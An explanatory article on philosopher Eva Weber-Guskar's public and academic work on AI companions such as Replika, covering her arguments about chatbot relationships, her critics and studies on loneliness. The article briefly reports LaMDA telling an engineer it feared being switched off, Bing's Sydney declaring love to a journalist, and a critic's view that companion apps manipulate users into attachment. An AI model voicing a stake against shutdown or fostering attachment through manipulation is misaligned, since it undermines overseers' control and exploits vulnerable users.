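# Eva Weber-Guskar in the German public debate on AI companions such as Replika

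## Eva Weber-Guskar and her public contributions on AI companions

AI companions are chatbot apps that companies offer as friends, partners or confidants. Eva Weber-Guskar, a philosopher of emotions at Ruhr University Bochum, has lectured since 2021 on Replika, one of the best known, first to colleagues and then to general audiences in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. She usually uses the term "social chatbot" for a program that is made for personal conversation and does not claim to provide therapy. She defends some of the attachments people form to them, and she wants citizens, rather than a few large companies, to decide how the technology enters public life.

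Weber-Guskar came to chatbots through her work on emotions. She wrote her doctoral thesis at the Free University of Berlin on understanding emotions, and her second thesis, which German universities expect of future professors, on human dignity, according to Rausgegangen's event notice *Prof. Dr. Eva Weber-Guskar mit »Gefühle der Zukunft« (GEGEN DEN STROM)*. She has been Heisenberg Professor of Ethics and Philosophy of Emotions at Ruhr-Universität Bochum since December 2019. The university's *Profile of Professorship* lists the ethics of emotional AI as her current focus in applied ethics, alongside work on time and the good life. She is also an associate editor of the *International Journal of Social Robotics*. The university also lists her advanced seminar on language models, which covers friendship, intimacy and love with "artificial interlocutors".

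Weber-Guskar's interest in artificial companions predates the current AI boom. In June 2018 she gave a conference paper in Tallinn titled "Can a Robot Be Your Friend?", and in December 2019 she spoke in Bayreuth about robot pets and holograms as "affective partners". In *Talks/ Events*, Ruhr-Universität Bochum's list of her appearances, Replika first appears by name in June 2021, nearly a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

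Part of her public role is helping other philosophers reach an audience. She co-founded PhilPublica, a German-language web portal for public philosophy that grew out of a joint working group of two philosophical societies. PhilPublica also runs workshops in philosophy journalism for students and doctoral candidates. Since autumn 2023 she has headed "Denkraum", a series of philosophical conversations at the theatre in Oberhausen. According to her university profile, which names no examples, she also occasionally writes journalistic articles.

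### Replika

Eugenia Kuyda, a Russian-born journalist, was running Luka, a technology company whose main product recommended restaurants, when her best friend died in a car accident in 2015. Rödder, who met her in San Francisco, writes in *AI Can’t Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One* that Kuyda, out of grief, began to program a chatbot to replace him. Kuyda says she built it from his text messages. Luka released Replika to the public in November 2017.

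Replika users create a character and write or talk to it as they would to a friend on a messenger service. In the early version, users answered a series of questions and the program adapted to their answers. Today, a large language model generates the replies, producing words based on their statistical fit with the preceding text. Luka offers the basic version for free and sells subscriptions with additional features, including romance.

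People use Replika for casual chat, life coaching, mental health and love affairs, according to OODA Loop's introduction to an interview with Kuyda. Luka once removed erotic messaging, then quickly restored it after some users reported that the change had led to mental health crises. Kuyda says she does not want to replace human beings and is trying to create a new category of relationship. This aim seems slightly at odds with the app's origin. Kuyda's wording is also close to that of Weber-Guskar, whose interest in "new kinds of relationship" is philosophical rather than commercial like Kuyda's.

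Replika user Sarah Trainor has a companion called Bud, who has green hair and tattooed arms. She credits Bud with teaching her to give and accept love again and with helping her through the pandemic and personal losses. *Verliebt in einen Bot*, an article on the South Tyrolean news site stol.it, repeats her testimonial, but it comes from Replika's own website, so the company chose it. It still shows the kind of experience Weber-Guskar is trying to describe.

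### Affective computing and GPT-4o

Affective computing is the branch of computer science that deals with human emotion. Rosalind Picard founded it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology at the end of the 1990s and defined it broadly, as computing that "relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". In the introduction to her book *Gefühle der Zukunft* ("Feelings of the Future"), Weber-Guskar narrows this definition to three tasks. Germany's federal agency for civic education (bpb) offers the introduction and table of contents online.

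The first task is to recognise feelings. Her examples include cameras used to detect tiredness in a driver's eyes, microphones used to detect aggression in American schools, and software that analyses the faces of a test audience during an advertisement. The second is to stimulate feelings deliberately, since someone whose Facebook posts suggest loneliness may be easier to tempt with a smart outfit for going out. The third is to simulate feelings, as a voice assistant does when it laughs. None of these tasks requires the machine to feel anything. Weber-Guskar regards attempts to build systems that do feel as a research niche, and writes that for most applications, whether the system has feelings is irrelevant.

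Replika performs the second and third tasks openly. It can perform the first only to the extent that a user's feelings are evident from their words, unless it also has access to their voice or face.

When Weber-Guskar began thinking about the book in spring 2023, the public was arguing over two conversations. Google's language system LaMDA had told the engineer Blake Lemoine that it was deeply afraid of being switched off, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, under the name Sydney, had declared its love to the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose. She thought the debate focused on the wrong systems, because engineers had built and trained them only to process language, while a different and younger field worked on emotion. She had to revise that view a year later, when OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. GPT-4o had an expressive voice with a charming laugh, and through a camera it could pick up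 signs of feeling in the user's face and respond to them. The product combined the recognition and simulation of emotion with a general language model. She writes that she had expected the two fields to merge, but not so quickly.

May 2024 is a reasonable turning point for general-purpose assistants, but it fits AI companions less well. Replika was simulating affection, and drawing it from its users, long before then. Weber-Guskar had lectured on people's feelings for it sixteen months before GPT-4o added a face-reading camera, a voice and a far larger public. *Normative Issues of Affective Computing*, an academic text she wrote with the media scholar Anna Tuschling, accounts better for this earlier history. It traces two lines by which computers became "emotional": users took digital devices into their private lives and grew attached to them, and computer scientists separately made emotion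 a technical subject. Replika belongs to both lines, and no particular product launch marks the turning point on the first.

### The book

The Berlin trade publisher Ullstein published Weber-Guskar's *Gefühle der Zukunft*, subtitled "How we are changing our lives with emotional AI", in 2024. Of its four chapters, "My feelings" deals with self-tracking and self-knowledge, "Your feelings" with surveillance, advertising and privacy, "Our feelings" with relationships to chatbots, and the last with whether an AI could have feelings of its own. The third chapter, about a quarter of the text, covers AI companions. It runs from ELIZA, the conversation program of the 1960s, to Replika, then discusses the appearance of friendship and love, new kinds of relationship, the dangers of fiction, and the challenge of new emotional repertoires (the ranges of feelings and ways of relating that people have learned).

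In the introduction, Weber-Guskar says she wants to draw attention to the technology, explain it and prompt a discussion of whether and how to develop it responsibly. She promises no finished answers. She also rejects technological fatalism and asks how people want to change their lives with these systems, rather than how the systems will change them.

Weber-Guskar thinks philosophy should look for criteria for judging social robots and chatbots, and an anecdote about Maja Matarić shows why. Matarić, a leading researcher on robots that help patients with therapy and rehabilitation, defends her machines enthusiastically at conferences. Over coffee after a lecture, however, she was pessimistic about social chatbots and called them very bad for young people who already spend too much time online. Weber-Guskar asks how these two judgments are compatible. If a smiling robot may cheer up someone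 who is ill, why may a chatbot not distract or calm someone who is well? One could reply that a supervised exercise programme and an app that sells subscriptions differ in more than the user's health, which would already be a criterion of the kind she is looking for.

She also argues that one should describe a new phenomenon with great care before judging it. She draws this lesson from the steam engine, which people once feared as a threat to humanity in terms much like those now used about AI.

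### The public record

Most of the entries below come from Weber-Guskar's list of talks, which leaves out press and radio and is missing at least one reading, the one in Hagen. For most events, the list gives only a title, place and date, with no record of what she said.

| Date | Place or outlet | Form and subject | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Denkwerkstatt project, University of Halle blog | Interview on AI and consciousness | Full text |
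| 26 January 2023 | Haus der Universität, Düsseldorf | Lecture, "Gefühle für Replika?" | Abstract and link to a stream |
| 23 July 2023 | Deutschlandfunk Nova | The same lecture as a podcast | Advance notice of the audio |
| 9 September 2024 | Robert Jungk Library, Salzburg | Lecture on the book | Title |
| 20 September 2024 | Conference on Practical Philosophy, Passau | Plenary lecture on feelings for chatbots | University's report |
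| 8 October to 12 December 2024 | Hamburg, Flensburg, Cologne | Talk and two lectures on the book | Titles |
| 14 December 2024 | Science festival, Heidelberg | Lecture on emotional relationships with a "virtual counterpart" | Title |
| 18 December 2024 | Philosophical Society, Zurich | Lecture on the ethics of affective computing | Title |
| 16 January 2025 | Friedrich Naumann Foundation, online | Talk on the book | Title |
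| 13 March 2025 | Deutsches Technikmuseum, Berlin | Talk on the book for the initiative Mission KI | Title |
| 11 April 2025 | Ravensburg | Reading | Title |
| 18 to 20 June 2025 | Libraries in Bad Tabarz, Gera and Rudolstadt | Reading tour for Thuringia's centre for political education | Title |
| 15 July 2025 | LMU Munich | Ethics talk on the book | Title |
| 30 August 2025 | Futurium, Berlin | Public conversation on artificial emotions | Programme note |
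| No date given | Kulturzentrum Pelmke, Hagen | Reading and discussion | Organiser's notice |

In *Über Künstliche Intelligenz philosophieren* (Weber-Guskar, 2020), Weber-Guskar answers interview questions at length, though not about companions. Pupils who had taken a course on artificial persons in film supplied the questions. Most are about AI in general, its goals and its possible consciousness, while the last two concern *Ex Machina* (2015), in which a programmer falls for a robot. Her answers are mostly about consciousness. She distinguishes representing a tree from what it is like to see one, and adds self-consciousness as a further sense of the word. She sees no reason in principle why only biological beings should be conscious. But she considers trying to build a conscious machine "dangerous and senseless", because a being that can suffer has a moral claim on us, and we could then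 no longer give it the dirty and dangerous work for which we wanted machines. The same conclusion is also a section heading in the last chapter of her 2024 book.

She went further in that interview and said she saw no reason to create beings that merely look as if they deserve moral consideration. She was talking about humanoid robots, and the interview does not mention Replika. At the time, as she told the pupils, even the best conversation programs could talk about fewer things than a small child. Her remark therefore does not necessarily conflict with her later, friendlier view of chatbots.

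Weber-Guskar's central public contribution on AI companions is her Düsseldorf lecture. The abstract, *Feelings for Replika*, from the Center for Advanced Internet Studies (CAIS) in Bochum, notes that millions of people converse with Replika and that many develop positive feelings for it. It then sets out the lecture's two questions: whether this can be called a real relationship, and whether such a relationship can enrich a human life or is fundamentally problematic. In *Deutschlandfunk Nova Recording* (2023), a notice of 28 June 2023, CAIS announced that the public broadcaster would release the lecture on 23 July, from 6 p.m. and afterwards on the common podcast platforms.

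Our source for the Passau lecture is the University of Passau's *Philosophical answers to pressing questions*, a summary in the words of the university's reporter. It includes cases that had made headlines: a journalist to whom a program confesses its love, a woman who gets engaged to a chatbot, and a pensioner who discusses the Bible with one. The report is good evidence for the positions Weber-Guskar presented, but not for her wording.

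Between September 2024 and August 2025, Weber-Guskar appeared at least twelve times under the title of the book or a close variant of it. Not all twelve should be counted as contributions on AI companions, since the book also covers car cameras and mood tracking, and only one public event on the list, the Düsseldorf lecture, has Replika in its title. The organisers of the Hagen event still advertised the view that the design of language models is not aimed at feelings, a view that Weber-Guskar gives up in the first pages of the book. They also quoted Fabrice Braun's review in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* of 17 August 2024, which praised the book as an overview of affective computing. By contrast, the Lange Nacht der Museen notice for the Berlin event, *With all my love, your AI*, started from the familiar film theme of love between humans and AI. It announced a 45-minute event in German at the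 Futurium, a museum about the future.

The Futurium evening is the latest public event on her list. The subject has stayed in the news since. On 8 June 2026 Die Zeit published *Verliebt in einen Bot* (2026), with a headline about whether AIs are the better partners. The researcher named in its keywords is Jessica Szczuka, a social psychologist who studies intimacy with machines.

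## Whether a person can have a friendship or love relationship with a chatbot

Weber-Guskar argues that nobody can be friends or partners with Replika in the demanding sense in which two people can, but that a person can have an emotional relationship with it, and that this relationship can be a good one. She put the question to a general audience in her Düsseldorf lecture and set out her reasoning in two academic texts in English. In *How to feel about emotionalized artificial intelligence?*, Weber-Guskar (2021) examined three objections to such attachments. In 2022 she returned to the objection she considers strongest, in "Reflecting (on) Replika", a chapter in the collection *Social Robotics and the Good Life*, edited by Loh and Loh (2023).

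Both texts consider only healthy adults who chose the program themselves, understand roughly how it works and also have friends and family. Weber-Guskar sets aside manipulation by companies, use in care homes and harmful side effects because she wants to know whether anything is wrong with the relationship itself. This focus makes her thesis easier to defend but leaves out many of the cases that worry her critics.

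One of Weber-Guskar's examples is Lydia, a single New Yorker who starts using Replika during the first lockdown in 2020. Lydia still phones her friends and family, but she talks to Replika in a special way about her problems, anxieties and hopes, and her mood improves after some depressed weeks. Her story closely resembles that of Libby, a woman in Houston who told the *New York Times* about her Replika, Micah. The example could be extended so that Lydia continues after the lockdown, confides in Replika every evening, and never doubts that it feels nothing.

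### What counts as a relationship

Weber-Guskar starts from psychology, where researchers commonly define relationships by interaction and treat emotions as secondary. In her chapter for Loh and Loh she builds a definition in three stages:

- An individual relationship is an extended series of interactions between two individuals. They draw on information about each other that comes partly from these interactions, and something new emerges from the series.
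- The relationship is affective if "relationship emotions" emerge, such as enjoying time together or being sad about a misunderstanding.
- It is good if "relationship goods" emerge too. These are benefits, such as companionship, trust or encouragement, that nobody could enjoy outside a relationship.

In her definition, Weber-Guskar writes "individual" instead of "personal" and "information" instead of "knowledge" so that the wording does not rule out a machine. Lydia and Replika meet the definition because the program stores what Lydia tells it and uses it in later conversations. Owners and their dolls or ordinary cars do not, because these objects cannot respond to them.

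Weber-Guskar credits Replika with modest benefits, including encouragement, one-sided attachment, a place to express intimate thoughts, introspection and the feeling of not being alone. Practice with the program may also help users develop intimacy with other people.

Weber-Guskar's argument is weakest in its use of the notion of a relationship good, which she borrows from the philosopher Anca Gheaus. Gheaus wrote of relationships "with other people". Weber-Guskar quotes these words when she introduces the notion, but replaces them with an ellipsis when she applies it to Replika. Yet her critics dispute whether the goods of company can exist without another person. Some of these goods may not require a relationship at all. Lydia, for example, could get introspection from a diary. Weber-Guskar has a better case with support that depends on a shared history, since Lydia does not have to explain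 everything from scratch each evening.

### Self-deception

The first objection in the 2021 paper comes from a debate about Paro, a robot seal used in care homes. Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in 2006 that Paro only works if it deceives patients. Weber-Guskar extends the argument to relationships in general. In this version, anyone in an affective relationship must believe that the other side has feelings. Replika has none, so either someone has deceived Lydia or she is deceiving herself, and both are wrong. Oliver Bendel, who writes on machine ethics, seems to her to hold a similar view, because he wants robots built for personal relationships to remind users occasionally that the robots are machines.

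Assuming nobody has deceived Lydia, Weber-Guskar argues that Lydia need not be deceiving herself either, because she may be imagining. Weber-Guskar takes this idea of "imaginative perception" from the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn. When we watch a film, we perceive the characters as if they were feeling beings, and they move us, though we believe nothing false about them. Lydia can perceive Replika as pleased to hear from her in the same way. If this is harmless when we watch films, it should also be harmless when Lydia talks to Replika.

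Weber-Guskar then raises doubts about her own reply. A companion is part of daily life, unlike a film, which ends. Readers cannot change what Anna Karenina does, but Replika responds to its users and remembers earlier conversations. Perhaps nobody can keep up imaginative play all the time, or perhaps those who can are hard to distinguish from people who deceive themselves. She leaves this to empirical research. In a footnote she adds that imagination may work better in limited sessions, which would make Lydia's evening chats an easier case than a hologram that is always present in someone's flat.

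She has two further replies. The first is that self-deception is not as bad as deceiving others, since self-deceivers still know the truth in some way, and a happy illusion may make for a better life than an unhappy truth. This concedes a lot, because it accepts the charge and disputes only how serious it is. The second comes from Daniel Dennett, who held that we may ascribe beliefs and feelings to any system when doing so is the best way to predict its behaviour, whatever is going on inside. Lydia could then say that Replika "wants" to cheer her up without making a mistake. Weber-Guskar admits that being able to predict a system's behaviour this way does not by itself justify affection for it.

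Monti (2026) points to decades of research showing that people apply social rules to technology without consciously believing that it is human. This supports Weber-Guskar's narrow point that Lydia's attachment does not require a false belief. But Monti also asks what may be misleading about expecting a caring relationship from something unable to care. Lydia could have accurate beliefs about Replika and still come to expect care that it cannot give.

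### Lack of mutuality

Mutuality is the condition that both sides of a relationship feel and care for each other. Critics argue that a good affective relationship requires mutuality, so a relationship with an AI system cannot be good because the system has no emotions. Weber-Guskar accepts that Replika has no emotions but denies that every good relationship needs mutuality. In the Replika chapter, she distinguishes three possible meanings of the term.

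Mutual feeling could mean that both sides feel equally strongly, but hardly anyone requires this, since in many good relationships one person loves more. It could also mean that both have the same kind of feeling, but parents love a baby in a way the baby cannot return, and people have good friendships with others whose mental disabilities rule out certain emotions. One might object that friends choose each other, while a baby does not choose its parents. Weber-Guskar answers that Replika does not choose Lydia either, which makes the baby the better comparison.

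The remaining meaning of mutuality is that both sides can feel something at all. Babies do not help Weber-Guskar here, because they have feelings. She also cites canaries and hamsters, whose owners report real benefits although the animals' emotional capacities are debatable. But a canary's owner can at least wonder whether the bird is fond of her, while Lydia knows that Replika is not. Weber-Guskar sees that she needs a further argument. She argues that existing relationships do not set the limits of what a good relationship can be, and that a new kind should be judged by whether it produces relationship goods. She adds that psychologists recognise "complementary" relationships, in which the two sides do very different things, and suggests that one side might feel while the other does not. Her case against mutuality therefore depends more on her definition of a good relationship than on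 babies or pets.

The 2021 paper has a more independent argument about what Lydia's feelings are directed at. She can appropriately be happy that Replika compliments her, or about the conversation itself, but not because Replika is happy, since it is not. Affection, in Weber-Guskar's minimal sense, means valuing an individual for more than its usefulness, which one can do without thinking that it has feelings.

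In her chapter for Loh and Loh, Weber-Guskar considers the objection that a good relationship would have to benefit Replika too. She replies that we require benefits on both sides in order to rule out exploitation, and that a program to which nothing matters cannot be exploited. "Replika doesn't give a damn," she writes. Her argument does not address whether the company exploits Lydia.

Weber-Guskar acknowledges that Replika lacks three things human friends can offer. Human friends understand a feeling because they have had similar ones. They can give moral recognition, which comes from being vulnerable themselves. They could also end the relationship, and part of the joy and fear of having a friend comes from knowing this. But Replika gives steady attention without tiring or judging, and she thinks it can do better than a human being in small matters, such as reminding someone on a bad day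 that things will improve.

Friends owe each other help, and many couples owe each other fidelity, but a chatbot has no moral agency and cannot fulfil such norms. Weber-Guskar calls this objection important but sets it aside because it would require a different definition of a relationship. The omission is serious for the question of friendship, since being someone's friend partly means having obligations to them.

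### Moral negligence

The third objection in the 2021 paper concerns other people. In another of Weber-Guskar's examples, Karen has lived for years with a robot dinosaur. When a car is about to hit both the dinosaur and a child, she saves the dinosaur. The question is whether her attachment has distorted her values.

Weber-Guskar considers a defence based on Bernard Williams, who thought that a man who can save only his wife or a stranger should not have to work out whether he may choose his wife. If close relationships create special duties, perhaps Karen has one to her robot. Weber-Guskar rejects this for present machines, because what we owe within a relationship also depends on what the other party is, and saving a life normally comes before saving a thing. Karen's attachment does not change what she is allowed to do, even if it changes what she wants to do. The same applies to Lydia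 if she ignores a friend's emergency call because she is in the middle of a chat.

A milder version of the objection, which fits Lydia better, is that time and emotional energy are limited. By one estimate, people can be seriously close to only about five others at once. Lydia's neighbours may need a lot of her energy, while Replika needs none. Weber-Guskar grants that one may find it deplorable when someone gives special affection to a robot instead of a neighbour's child. But nobody has a right to be loved, so Lydia neglects no duty, and a rule dictating how people distribute their affection would violate their autonomy. Weber-Guskar also doubts that everyone needs other people in order to flourish. A machine could be unthreatening company for someone with a history of abuse.

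This argument works against a general duty to love one's neighbours, but less well for the friends Lydia already has, to whom she does owe time and attention. Weber-Guskar replies that a relationship with a robot does not prevent other relationships. That is true of Lydia by assumption, but whether it is true of real users is an empirical question.

### Fiction and new emotional repertoires

The fictionalist account develops the idea of imaginative perception into the general view that what people feel for a chatbot resembles what they feel for characters in a novel or film. This explains how Lydia can be fond of Replika while knowing the facts, without implying that she is a fool or a pioneer.

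The main difficulty with comparing feelings for robots to feelings for fiction is that the former can move some people to act. A reader may weep for Anna Karenina but does not try to save her. Blatter and Weber-Guskar took up this problem in a 2023 commentary on Clark and Fischer, who hold that people treat social robots as depictions of social agents, much as a puppet depicts a character. On that theory, feelings for robots should be like feelings for fiction. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' publications, some people's reactions nevertheless have the motivational force of ordinary emotions. Blatter and Weber-Guskar offer two explanations for the mismatch, both of which keep the depiction theory.

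Weber-Guskar recounts in her book that Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer in the LaMDA case, even hired a lawyer for the system. But his case is a poor test of the fictionalist account because he believed that the system had feelings. Lydia's case is a better test, because if she declines an invitation so as not to miss her evening chat, her feelings guide her action and no false belief explains it. A fictionalist could answer that people also stay at home for a television series. But they stay to watch it, while Lydia may stay because she does not want to let Replika down, which would be hard to describe as enjoying a fiction.

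Weber-Guskar instead proposes treating these attachments as a new kind of relationship with its own emotional repertoire, which people would have to learn. One section of her 2024 book is headed "Not one for everything, but something for many: new kinds of relationship". Her earlier analysis of affection suggests that, to learn this repertoire, Lydia might keep her pleasure in the conversation and her gratitude for the comfort but unlearn her worry about Replika's well-being and her guilt about neglecting it. This would be hard for her, because companies design the program to behave as if it had a well-being.

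The talks listed by Ruhr-Universität Bochum show a change in Weber-Guskar's subject between 2021 and 2025. In May 2021 she spoke on "Challenging the Myth of Mutuality". In February 2023, in Heidelberg, she asked whether "interaction without intersubjectivity" could extend the range of our emotional relationships. In September 2024, in Passau, her title referred to illusions, fictions and alternative emotional repertoires, and in March 2025, in Munich, she asked whether it was "all just a game". In July 2025, in Essen, she spoke on "fictionalist and realist accounts" of human-chatbot interaction.

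Weber-Guskar's main thesis seems not to have changed. In her 2021 paper she already wrote of widening the spectrum of affective relationships, and included both the comparison with fiction and the doubts about it. The focus of the discussion has moved from whether the machine must feel to what the user is doing when she feels something for it. Weber-Guskar's tone may also have become more cautious. In their journal introduction, which cites work from 2025, Tuschling and Weber-Guskar describe a debate about how far such relationships are possible and whether they are beneficial or dangerous. This is weak evidence that she has changed her mind, because the introduction has two authors and is meant to survey a field.

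### Misselhorn and Loh

Catrin Misselhorn, a philosopher at the University of Göttingen, gives the strongest case against Weber-Guskar, although she helped to supply one of Weber-Guskar's arguments. Her thesis is the headline of an interview with the psychotherapist Mathias Heinicke for the magazine *PPP*, *Wir brauchen ein Subjekt als Gegenüber* ("We need a subject as counterpart"). In the long version (Heinicke 2024), he asks mainly about therapy apps, and Misselhorn answers that a suffering person needs someone who at least perceives the suffering as suffering. She says that leaving a patient to an app alone treats the patient partly as an object, as if she had no claim to be heard by anyone who could really understand her.

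Applied to Lydia, the argument is that in confiding she wants someone to know how she feels, as well as to put her feelings into words. Replika produces the sentences that a person who knew would say, but without anyone knowing. Misselhorn was talking about patients and Lydia is healthy, but the point may apply even more strongly to friendship, since a patient might be content with good advice.

Misselhorn also denies that knowing an app has no feelings protects the user from reacting to it emotionally, because the perception deceives regardless of the knowledge. She therefore suspects that apps which have to simulate emotion are always manipulative. She takes the fact that people felt understood even by a program as simple as ELIZA only as evidence of how strongly humans tend to humanise things. She is harsher about Replika, saying that such apps try to force attachment by manipulation.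 She and Weber-Guskar describe much the same experience of seeing feeling where one knows there is none, but Weber-Guskar compares it to the cinema, while Misselhorn treats it as a deception that someone has built. The cinema comparison fits users who seek out the game and can stop better than it fits the young patients of Heinicke's partner, a child and adolescent psychotherapist. Many of these patients use Replika heavily and often call it their "Freundin", which can mean a female friend or a girlfriend.

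Janina Loh, a philosopher of technology and co-editor of the collection with the Replika chapter, goes further than Weber-Guskar in accepting such relationships. *Ich und es*, an essay Loh wrote around 2018, before today's chatbots, begins with an old woman who rode a Berlin bus every day just to be among people. Loh concludes that humans can form relationships with anyone and anything, sometimes without any definite counterpart. Aristotle ruled out friendship with things that have no soul, but what has a soul is disputed and views differ between cultures. Loh instead proposes that the better a counterpart can answer a person's needs, the more that person can have a relationship with it, including friendship. Each person decides what counts as a satisfying answer.

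The case for this rests partly on respect. Loh cites Michelle, a Berliner in a committed relationship with a Boeing 737-800, and Aaron Chervenak, who married his iPhone in Las Vegas. Both say the object gives them what they expect from love, including rest, conversation and appreciation, though neither claims it has a soul. Loh asks who is entitled to rank their affection below others. Loh's example from E. T. A. Hoffmann's *Der Sandmann* is less helpful. The student Nathanael loves Olimpia, a wooden automaton, without knowing what she is, so his love depends on the deception that Lydia's case excludes. Loh's condition is also one-sided, because it covers what a friend does for me but not what I owe the friend. This would make a very good service hard to distinguish from a friendship.

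The three were not answering one another, but their views lead to different conclusions about Michelle and Lydia. For Loh, Michelle has a love relationship if the aircraft meets her needs, and Lydia has a friend to the extent that Replika meets hers. Weber-Guskar would deny that Michelle has a relationship at all, because an aircraft does not respond to her in particular. In her view, Lydia does have a relationship, and it is good because it brings her recognisable benefits, but it is not a friendship. For Misselhorn, Lydia has only the illusion that someone is listening.

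Loh, Weber-Guskar and Misselhorn would also disagree about what happens as the program improves. If Replika became better at comforting Lydia, Loh would have to call it more of a friend, and Weber-Guskar could add to her list of goods. Misselhorn would worry more, because a more convincing simulation manipulates more effectively and Lydia would still not be talking to anyone. Weber-Guskar agrees with Misselhorn that recognition is missing. The two disagree about whether a relationship without recognition can be good within its limits, or whether recognition is what Lydia was looking for when she began to confide in Replika.

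## Loneliness and the effect of AI companions on human relationships

Unlike Lydia, real users may have no friends or family, and a question in the German debate is whether AI companions attract lonely people, comfort them or make them lonelier. Three of Weber-Guskar's claims are empirical: that chatbots can steady people in difficult times, that a bond with a machine does not prevent other bonds, as she held in 2021, and that having a chatbot as a constant companion is risky. Her view that nobody has a right to be loved is a value judgement, so a survey could not refute it.

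### Relief in difficult times

Weber-Guskar writes in her book's introduction on the bpb website that some people recommend therapy apps, but only for patients who are waiting for a place in therapy or already in treatment. She says social chatbots can nevertheless stabilise people's feelings in difficult situations, such as the pandemic lockdowns, and cites the many reports by users as evidence.

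Weber-Guskar claims only that chatbots can have this effect. That is probably true, and a few honest reports are enough to support it. The reports cannot show how often it happens, because people whom Replika bored or upset have less reason to write about it. They also cannot show that Replika caused the improvement, since moods often recover without help. The lockdowns were also unusual because, while governments restricted contact, an hour with Replika took hardly any time away from other people. That may not be true in an ordinary year.

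The introduction also mentions a newspaper story about a man with a long depression. No therapy had worked, and he reportedly found a way out with Replika alone. Weber-Guskar uses the story, along with billboards that supposedly react to people's moods, as an example of what many people reject immediately because it seems uncanny or unnecessary, not as proof that the app treats depression. The story would be very weak evidence of a cure, since nobody knows how the man would have fared without the app.

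Relief can also come quickly to people who are not lonely. Christoph Koch, a journalist who published a book on emotional relationships with AI in 2026, tried a voice program called Maya one evening in a hotel in Austin, Texas, after a tiring day at a conference. In Reinboth's *Du musst nicht einsam sein, um dich in eine KI zu verlieben* ("You don't have to be lonely to fall in love with an AI"), an interview of 17 August 2026 in the magazine Krautreporter, he says that he chatted for a quarter of an hour, felt more awake afterwards, and that it did him more good than scrolling through Instagram would have. For many evenings, Instagram may be the right comparison, and it sets a lower standard than a friend would.

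### Matarić's two judgements

The roboticist Maja Matarić considers social chatbots very bad for the young, but she hopes that her own robots will ease loneliness. She wants them to help people help themselves. The robots smile often, and their mere presence should at least make people feel less alone. Weber-Guskar thinks the same basic question underlies both judgements: how far should we entangle ourselves emotionally with machines?

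Evidence that a device works would not answer this, because a robot could cheer up a patient and still draw her into an attachment she would be better off without. Weber-Guskar leaves the question open in the introduction. One possible answer, which would make Matarić's position consistent, is that such a machine is acceptable when it leads people on to something else. The robot gets a patient to exercise and has done its job when she can manage without it, whereas a chatbot that keeps a teenager online for another hour has no such end point.

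By this criterion, a user's health matters less than what the machine replaces. A healthy widower who would otherwise speak to nobody all day is closer to Matarić's patients than to the teenagers she discusses. But a patient with many visitors may lose some of that company if her family starts to rely on the robot.

Nicola Doering, a media psychologist at the Technical University of Ilmenau, is much less worried about the young. In *Die romantische Liebe zu KI-Gefährten*, an article for social workers, Doering (2026) argues that adolescent girls in particular may benefit from a protected space in which to explore romantic and sexual wishes. Girls still face strong social control, double standards and shaming, and many experience violence, including from boyfriends, so trying out such conversations with a machine first can feel empowering. Her argument is a reason to doubt a blanket judgement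 about young people, but she cites no trial that followed girls who used companions. Weber-Guskar likewise reports Matarić's remark without supporting data.

In the 2020 interview with school pupils, long before the book, Weber-Guskar said that we should develop AI that can help solve humanity's problems rather than AI that makes existing ones worse. She did not mention loneliness, but if it is one of these problems, then by her criterion the value of AI companions depends partly on whether people are less lonely or more lonely after months with one.

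### Loneliness as cause and effect

In a collaboration between OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Fang and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week randomised study with about 1,000 participants, which offers stronger evidence than testimonials. Goethe-Institut's *Artificial empathy* reports that the study linked intensive use of ChatGPT to greater loneliness and a stronger emotional attachment to the chatbot. Heavy users also socialised less with other people.

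The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to a type of conversation, but participants chose how much time to spend beyond a daily minimum. The link with loneliness concerns this self-chosen time, so it does not prove that chatbots make people lonely. Lonely people may talk to a chatbot for longer, long conversations may make people lonelier, or a bad month may cause both. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether the average participant would have been better off without one.

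It is also uncertain how far the result applies to Replika. Jessica Szczuka, a social psychologist at the University of Duisburg-Essen, distinguishes companion apps from general systems such as ChatGPT. In the chrismon interview *Warum verlieben sich Menschen in eine Künstliche Intelligenz?* (14 June 2026), she says that general systems are not designed to embody a fixed personality, whereas a companion has one and can write first, for example to say good morning. These features could make the comfort greater, the attachment harder to limit, or both. Four weeks is also short compared with the relationships of months and years that Doering describes.

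Szczuka's own research examines whether loneliness leads to attachment. She says that loneliness is not the main reason people enter a love relationship with a chatbot, though Koch had expected it to be. Koch told Reinboth that Szczuka and a doctoral student found that people who fall in love with chatbots more easily are not especially lonely or young, have not necessarily had bad relationships, and are as likely to be women as men. The largest difference was in their capacity for romantic fantasy, meaning how well they could engage with the idea of a relationship with an AI.

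This finding fits Weber-Guskar's comparison with fiction rather well, because it makes the user's imagination central to the attachment. It concerns what draws people into a relationship with a companion, so it does not show that companions leave loneliness unchanged. Someone who was not lonely at the start could still become lonely.

Doering is fairly optimistic about the second question. She writes that the data so far show mostly helpful experiences, especially among people who have no satisfying love relationship and cannot currently build one. For some of them, the companion was a support during a transition. It made illness easier to bear, softened suicidal crises or let them explore a marginalised sexual identity. She also lists fears of emotional and financial dependence and of a "fast-food contact" that pleases at first and isolates later, and notes press reports of delusions, divorces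 and suicides. Liebert and Becker (2026), among the harshest German critics, go further and use the phrase "digital colonisation of the inner life" in the subtitle of their edited volume *Künstliche Intimität*.

Doering and Szczuka do not contradict each other, since companions might help lonely people most even if loneliness does little to explain who falls in love with them. But much of the evidence that companions help comes from people who have stayed with one for some time, and those who left disappointed are harder to find.

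Ray Djufril, a researcher at the Technical University of Berlin, put written questions to just under 30 adult Replika users from several countries. According to a news agency report that Die Zeit carried on 8 June 2026, slightly more than half described a deep emotional relationship with the chatbot. Many regarded it as a real partner, with whom they had intense conversations and shared experiences such as travel. People used Replika particularly often when they found their human partnerships emotionally or physically unsatisfying.

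That last result is the most relevant to human relationships, and it has two possible explanations. Unhappy partners may turn to Replika for what they lack, or an endlessly patient chatbot may make a tired husband or wife look worse. Asking people about their relationships cannot establish whether the dissatisfaction or the use of Replika came first. The group is also too small to represent the users of an app that claims more than 42 million registrations, although that figure doesn't show how many people actually use it. The study does describe how committed users understand their own attachment. It also helps to explain how Szczuka can be right about loneliness, since a person can be dissatisfied with a partner without being lonely.

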